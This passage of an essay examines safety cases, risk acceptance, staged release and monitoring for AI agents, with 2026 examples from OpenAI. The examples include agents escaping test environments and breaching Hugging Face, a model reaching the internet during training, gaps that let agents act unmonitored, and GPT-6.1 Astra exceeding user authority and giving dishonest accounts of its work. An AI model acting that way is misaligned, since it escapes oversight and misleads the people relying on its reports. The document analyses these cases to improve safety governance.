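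In one counter-example, lowering confidence that the list of hazards is complete from 99.9% to 0.01% reduces the calculated confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. With methods that average confidence across subclaims, the author of a safety case can raise the result without any new evidence by dividing a subclaim into smaller ones. If one subclaim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the average is 72.5%. Dividing the first into 10 subclaims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

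Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a team should calculate confidence only after it has found the argument logically sound. A case with a 0.01% chance of a complete hazard list would fail that check. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the side claim, so confidence in the system's safety would fall to about 0.009%. They dismiss the averaging example as contrived because 10 smaller test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one.

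This answers the particular counter-examples but not the demand for evidence. A method can avoid known absurd results and still give wrong numbers, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't report a trial in which systems with higher scores were safer. A team also has to decide when a subclaim is "true" enough to pass the first stage, which involves the same judgement that the number was supposed to express.

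The numbers may still help a team find weak points. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, vary the confidence in each part of a case to see which part affects the conclusion most. This ranking may be useful even if the score for the overall conclusion is not. In its slides on Assurance 2.0, the security consultancy NCC Group (2024) likewise describes the numbers as a way to explore trade-offs rather than to deliver a verdict.

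Using words instead of numbers is also risky. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite as a cause of the failure. They also cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster, before which managers trusted a low calculated risk over their engineers' worries about seals in cold weather. For hazard B, the company could state its 10% doubt, list the reasons for it and also show the total risk at 5% and at 20%, where it would be about 0.011 a year. Readers could then see how much the total depends on the doubt figure, which nobody can measure.

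### Cases written to confirm safety

A team that already believes its system is safe may not look hard for defeaters. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report of the official inquiry, concluded that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Their work became a paperwork exercise, and they missed serious fire hazards in the design. They treated the long flying record, which was real evidence about common failures, as a reason not to look for rare ones.

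In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case encourages researchers at AI companies to look for reasons why a model is safe. He thinks the pressure is worse if the company would release the model anyway, since the case then serves mainly to make the company look good. He would prefer a "risk report" that collects the strongest evidence for and against the model being safe, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views. Independent experts would review it and comment on anything the company had removed.

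Greenblatt considers the objection that a risk report gives up the burden of proof that a safety case places on AI companies. Companies can avoid looking for bad news, so "no compelling evidence of risk" may mean that nobody searched. Greenblatt agrees that companies should bear this burden, but expects them to respond with poor safety cases. He doubts that a poor case would alarm the public enough to stop a release. He would allow a safety case inside the risk report, where others could criticise it.

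Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", whereas a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. They also oppose pairing safety cases with "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, because the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected that method. Their description of good practice is fair, but Greenblatt's objection is about what companies will do under commercial pressure. The Nimrod team also worked in an industry with established methods, and its members still lacked curiosity.

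The two positions are closer than they seem, because both call for someone to look for evidence against the system. Ord and colleagues suggest dividing a risk assessment between a blue team, which tries to estimate the risk objectively, and a red team, which tries to show that the danger is real. The teams then criticise each other's work and revise it. For hazard B, the red team could try to show that the agent was hiding an ability or that one trick would defeat both safeguards. The company should decide in advance which findings would delay the release, so that the red team's work can change the decision.

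## Accepting the risk, setting conditions and withdrawing acceptance

Once the red team has reported, someone has to decide whether the software company may release its agent. The engineers who built the agent know it best, but they have spent months on it and want people to use it. Safety-critical industries therefore usually have different people write the safety case, review it and make the decision.

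### Who answers for the decision

The company that runs a British nuclear plant writes its safety case, which is reviewed by assessors who did not work on it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can then refuse permission to go ahead. The company remains responsible for safety even when the regulator agrees, so it can't treat permission as proof that the plant is safe. After the Nimrod inquiry, the British armed forces made named senior officers personally answerable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate.

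Under the American defence standard MIL-STD-882E, only more senior officials may accept larger risks. A representative of the system's users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. This gives an aircraft's crew a say in the decision but gives none to the people who live under its flight path.

AI developers are starting to adopt similar rules. According to thezvi, OpenAI's September training guidelines call for the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to give approval, and for dissenting views to be recorded. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a model isn't limited to one level of management. More vetoes make a reckless release less likely, but each person who signs may assume that another has done the checking. A company can avoid this by letting many people refuse a release while holding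 one named person accountable for approving it.

In November, OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording does not specify which decisions must go to either body.

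OpenAI has also brought in outside reviewers. In November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. As thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
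- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for something to be removed simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms protect Apollo's judgement but don't give Apollo a veto.

### What the acceptance should record

If the chief executive of the software company signs a page that reads "approved for release", a successor can't tell what the chief executive believed or when to reconsider. A useful record for hazard A would have more detail:

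| Entry | Hazard A |
|---|---|
| Claim | With its present tools and permissions, and at no more than 10 million tasks a year, this version destroys or leaks data no more than 10 times a year on average |
| Criterion | The limit of 10 events a year, and ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3 |
| Estimate | Two events a year, or 2.8 after allowing for a 10% chance that the argument is wrong |
| Residual doubts | Some leaks may leave no trace; the tests included few database moves |
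| Dissent | The head of security wanted every customer to have backups first |
| Conditions | Caps on the number of tasks, and event counts that stop the release |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when the company retrains the model, if that is sooner |

The doubts and the dissent belong on the same page as the signature so that later managers know where to look first when something goes wrong. If they discover a leak six months after it happened, they will know that the chief executive had accepted that a leak could go undetected for that long.

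With an expiry date, the agent stops unless someone is willing to sign the acceptance again, rather than staying in use until someone shows that the acceptance was a mistake. British nuclear operators usually carry out a major review of each plant every 10 years, but a model that changes every few months needs a much shorter acceptance period. The acceptance also lapses early if the agent's yearly workload exceeds the 10 million tasks in the claim.

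The chief executive could not sign a similar page for hazard B. The company's best estimate is 0.0015 catastrophes a year, 300 times the imaginary regulator's limit, and most of the people at risk have never heard of the company.

### People who never agreed

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that we must ask whether it is acceptable to expose each particular person to a risk, not only whether the risk is acceptable in total. Hansson starts from a right not to have other people put one's health or property at risk. The right can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive a car. He allows exceptions when people exchange risks to everyone's advantage. Drivers may expose each other to the risk of a crash because each gains from being able to drive.

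On his criterion, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This is stricter than comparing total benefits with total harm. Suppose a clinic uses the software agent to manage its records. The clinic could argue that its present patients gain because they might get appointments sooner. Former patients, whose records the clinic still holds, face the same risk of a leak and may gain nothing, and the clinic's savings would not make up for that, however large they were.

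This criterion is weak because the word "system" can be read too broadly. A company could claim that everyone gains from technical progress and that its agent is part of that progress, and almost any risk would then pass. The former patients could reasonably ask for more than a share in progress. To be a real test, the criterion has to apply to a system small enough for a critic to examine, and the company has to show what the people at risk receive.

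Van Lier and colleagues hold that a residual risk must be limited, justified and open to revision. To explain what justifies a risk, they draw on the philosopher Behnam Taebi, who separates social acceptance from ethical acceptability. People may accept a technology because they lack information about it or have no realistic alternative, so the number of users doesn't show that its risks are justified. A small firm, for example, might sign up for the agent only because its competitors already use one. Van Lier and colleagues therefore ask who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation.

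This account was developed for robots and leaves open how it applies to language models. Its questions about power and compensation carry over easily because they don't depend on the system having a body. Its practical proposals, such as trying a robot out in a museum or hospital before allowing it into homes, are harder to transfer. A software agent is harder to confine than a robot kept in one room of a museum, because its mistakes can reach people anywhere.

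The same dispute has arisen over training, which exposes outsiders to risk before a product exists. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who objects that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks other businesses expect a guarantee that OpenAI will not interfere with them, and that OpenAI should train only if it can give one. thezvi would tolerate some expected interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did so, but not if the damage could be catastrophic. This is a sensible position on property damage but a less convincing one on private data, because money can't make leaked medical records private again.

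### What could stand in for consent

Hansson points out that requiring every affected person to agree would give each of them a veto, and most useful activities would stop. A company might instead ask what reasonable people would agree to, but it would be answering for them while having a financial interest in the answer.

For hazard A, the company can get real consent from its customers by telling them about the expected two events a year before they sign. It can't ask every person whose data those customers hold, but it can offer them some of what consent would have protected. Customers could tell people that an agent handles their records and let them opt out. The company could also compensate anyone whose data leaks. Suppose an event exposes 1,000 people and the company pays each of them $100:

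2 events × 1,000 people × $100 = $200,000 a year

Over 10 million tasks, this comes to two cents a task, so the company could hardly argue that it couldn't afford it. Van Lier and colleagues similarly suggest insurance schemes to compensate people harmed by faulty robots.

The company could also borrow from American defence practice and require the agreement of someone who represents the people at risk. A patients' group might appoint a representative for the clinic's former patients. This works only if the group can choose and replace its representative, because the company could pick someone likely to agree.

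None of this is enough for hazard B, because nobody can opt out of an epidemic and compensation does little for people who die. The best available substitute for consent is a decision by a public authority that voters can remove, made after an open debate about the size of the risk. Parliament's discussion of the Canvey Island plants, which underlies HSE's limit for large accidents, is a modest example. This substitute is incomplete because a national parliament can't consent for people in other countries, and a majority can vote to put a minority at risk. An authority would still have to show that the people exposed share in the benefits.

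If nobody asked the public to accept a risk beforehand, the public may try to withdraw permission afterwards. Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. California has also sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Lawsuits can hold a company to account, but usually only after the harm has happened.

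### From refusal to full release

Van Lier and colleagues would let a group of experts judge a risk acceptable, unacceptable, or potentially acceptable if reduced. In practice, the risk owner can refuse the release, allow it only for certain users or tasks, expand it in stages, or release the system fully.

A narrow release suits a system that is safe enough only for some users or purposes. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that most customers would get the model Astra without its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A small group of testers would get those abilities first, followed by members of a programme for defenders. OpenAI also planned to refuse more kinds of request from accounts it considered risky. Each group needs its own argument, because evidence that the restricted model is safe for the public doesn't show that the testers will keep the full model secure.

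In a staged release, the developer uses experience with a small group to decide whether to admit a larger one. Van Lier and colleagues take this approach from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who treats the introduction of a disruptive technology as a social experiment that should go step by step, put people's well-being first and allow for stopping. A medical trial needs its participants' agreement, and a company that tests its agent on customers should similarly tell them that they are in an early stage.

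The owner also has to consider whether anyone could reverse the decision. Buhl and colleagues note that a developer may offer a model only through an online service or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer can switch off a service but can't recall published weights, so an expiry date or stop condition would be useless after publication. The safety case for publishing them would have to hold for every later use and modification.

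A staged release gives little direct evidence about hazard B, because the first event would already be a catastrophe. The company's realistic choices are to refuse the release or to narrow it. If it removes the tools that made the agent useful for attacks, and outside experts with full access can't get essential help with an attack from the reduced agent, the company can argue that hazard B meets the regulator's limit and turn to the conditions for hazard A.

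### Conditions for the agent's release

The agent's 30,000 clean test tasks ruled out only failure rates above about 1 in 10,000. The company can choose the size of the first stage so that even this rate would cause no more than a full year's allowance of harm:

100,000 tasks × 1/10,000 = 10 events

If the first stage is clean, the upper bound falls to 3 in 100,000, and a second stage of 300,000 tasks would cause at most about nine events. The same reasoning gives a third stage of 1.3 million tasks. The company then needs a count of events that will stop each stage:

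| Stage | Cap on tasks | Events that stop it | Chance of stopping an agent that averages 2 events a year | Chance of stopping one that averages 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 | 1 | 2% | 63% |
| Second | 300,000 | 1 | 6% | 95% |
| Third | 1.3 million | 2 | 3% | Over 99% |
| Full release | 10 million a year | 6 in a year | 2% | Over 99% |

The yearly averages are for an agent that does 10 million tasks. An agent as good as the engineers expect would probably get through all the stages, while one 10 times over the limit would probably not get past the second.

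For the full release, the company should stop well before the eleventh event. If the agent really averaged 10 events a year, it would reach six in about 93% of years, on average after about seven months. If the company stopped at six, it could investigate while the year's total was still within the limit.

The three stages total 1.7 million tasks. If all of them finish without an event, that would be enough for engineers who began 90% confident in the agent, but not for those who began 50% confident. The chief executive therefore has to decide before the third stage ends whose starting confidence to use. If that stage has one event, the company should extend it instead of moving on.

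The speed of the first stage matters as well as the number of tasks. At full speed, the agent would finish the stage in less than four days, but the company might not discover a leak for weeks. The company could instead spread the stage over eight weeks, at 12,500 tasks a week. If the agent leaked data once in 10,000 tasks and the company learned of each leak a week late, there would be only about one more leak before the company stopped the agent. At full speed, the agent would finish the stage, with about 10 leaks, before the company learned of the first.

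Large firms with backups would lose least from a mistake, so they are the safest customers for the first stage. But their clean record would be weak evidence of safety at small firms, where nobody checks the agent's requests. The company could admit small firms in the second stage, give them free backups and count their events separately.

Stopping should be easier than starting again. An engineer on duty should be able to take away the agent's power to delete or send data without waiting for the chief executive, while a restart should need the chief executive's signature and an explanation of the cause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule for OpenAI's research. After a highest-priority alert, teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the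 burden of proof stays on the people who want to continue.

The company also has to plan for customers who depend on the agent. A clinic that can't manage its records while the agent is stopped may miss appointments. If nobody has prepared a manual alternative, managers will have a good reason to ignore the stop condition.

### Keeping the claims under watch

Counting events shows whether the top claim still holds, but usually only after someone has suffered a loss. The company can get earlier warnings by attaching an indicator to each claim below it:

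| Claim | Indicator | Result that reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Customers read the agent's requests | Share of planted wrong requests that they approve | Above 20% |
| Customers' tasks resemble the tests | Share of tasks that move a database | Above 10%, compared with 5% in earlier records |
| The company notices leaks | Share of simulated leaks that it finds within a day | Below 90% |
| The agent rarely exceeds its authority | Blocked attempts per million tasks | Twice the rate in tests |

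The figure of 20% comes from the safety case. The engineers expect the confirmation step to cut events from 10 a year to two, so customers have to refuse four in five harmful requests. If they approved half of the planted ones, the company should expect about five events a year, even if none had yet happened. (The planted requests would do nothing if a customer approved them.)

Blocked attempts are worth counting because an effective safeguard can hide the fact that a model is getting worse. thezvi argues that companies should record a misalignment incident as soon as a model attempts a misaligned action, even if a safeguard prevents it. This would produce more incidents to investigate, many of them trivial, but it would also let the company see a trend before anyone is harmed.

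Simulated leaks test whether the monitoring would detect a real one, since a month with no reported incidents may mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody noticed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it happened.

The company can also update its estimate of the risk as the records come in. Before release, its reviewers thought there was a 90% chance that the agent would average two events a year and a 10% chance that the argument was wrong and it would average 10. Suppose the agent then has three events in its first three months at full volume. That would happen about 1.3% of the time with an average of two a year and about 21% of the time with an average of 10. The record is therefore about 17 times more likely if the argument was wrong, which raises the chance of that from 10% to 65%:

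| Events in the first three months | Chance that the argument was wrong | New estimate of events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 7% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 27% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 65% | 7.2 |

After three events, the company has not reached its stop count of six, and its estimate is still below 10 events a year. But the chief executive accepted a risk of 2.8 events a year, and that acceptance no longer matches the company's estimate. A sensible condition would require a new signature whenever the estimate doubles.

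This calculation allows for only two possible averages. If the true average were 50 a year, the estimate could never rise above 10, however many events occurred. The company should therefore also keep the stop counts, which don't depend on its assumptions about what might be wrong.

For hazard B, the company can update only the individual parts of the estimate. If it expected five serious attempts a year and its investigators found ten, the estimated risk would double. The company should also repeat the outside experts' tests whenever the agent gets new tools.

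### A long-running model returns to limited use

OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development or deployment when going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. In 2026 it withdrew or withheld acceptance several times, and each time it published enough for outsiders to identify which claim had failed.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the earliest case, which involved a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During monitored use by employees, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access. This disproved the claim that tests designed for models that work for shorter periods would show how this one behaved in use. OpenAI had also assumed that checking actions one at a time was enough, but a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to a result nobody would have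 approved.

OpenAI built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. It checked the changes by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

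The replays are good evidence that the safeguards work better on failures OpenAI already knew about, but much weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, because OpenAI designed the safeguards with the known ones in mind. The replays were also inexact, since the model did not always try the same thing again. Limited access therefore fit the evidence better than a full release would have.

### The summer pause

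After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, no one could still claim that its test environments would contain the agents or that its monitoring covered the research that needed it. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier training runs, which it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

A third claim failed because safeguards that were adequate for a less capable model were no longer enough. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Astra had played no part in the breach, but OpenAI had to withdraw its acceptance of work that had gone smoothly.

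OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided for each type of work whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place and checking the model's behaviour in smaller runs.

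OpenAI later tested the new monitoring on recorded activity from the July incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is a generous margin, even if the team needed an hour to respond. But the test covered only one incident, which OpenAI had already studied, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had this result when the large run restarted in August.

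### The autumn pause

About three weeks after that restart, OpenAI paused again because a research model had gained limited access to the internet during training. The incident disproved the claim that OpenAI's training environments kept models off the live internet. The claim about monitoring was better supported this time, because the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

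The pause lasted 11 days and covered both training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

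This evidence is stronger than a replay because the agents were looking for new weaknesses. But the conclusion does not rule out a route that takes some effort, or one that the monitors would notice. A decision to resume on that basis depends on the monitors working and on someone responding in time.

The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, published several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems on 22 October, from a review earlier in the year. At least one could have prevented agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. An owner who accepts a risk because of a fix should wait until it has been verified, or record the lack of verification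 as a residual doubt.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did not accept the risk of releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal testing, the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at staying within what the user had authorised and at being honest about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

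The two failures are worse together. If an agent exceeds its authority but reports it, the user can often undo the damage, and the developer can count the event. If it instead gives a false account of its work, the user may not know there is anything to undo. For the software agent, the combination would increase the number of events and leave some of them out of the records the company relies on.

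OpenAI has not resumed this release, and in November it still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back. It plans to look for the cause of the problem and to train later models from the same base, rewarding the right behaviour. A later model could learn from those rewards to do well on the tests without becoming more honest in use, so OpenAI will need evidence from tests it did not use in training. It has not published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether the next model meets it.
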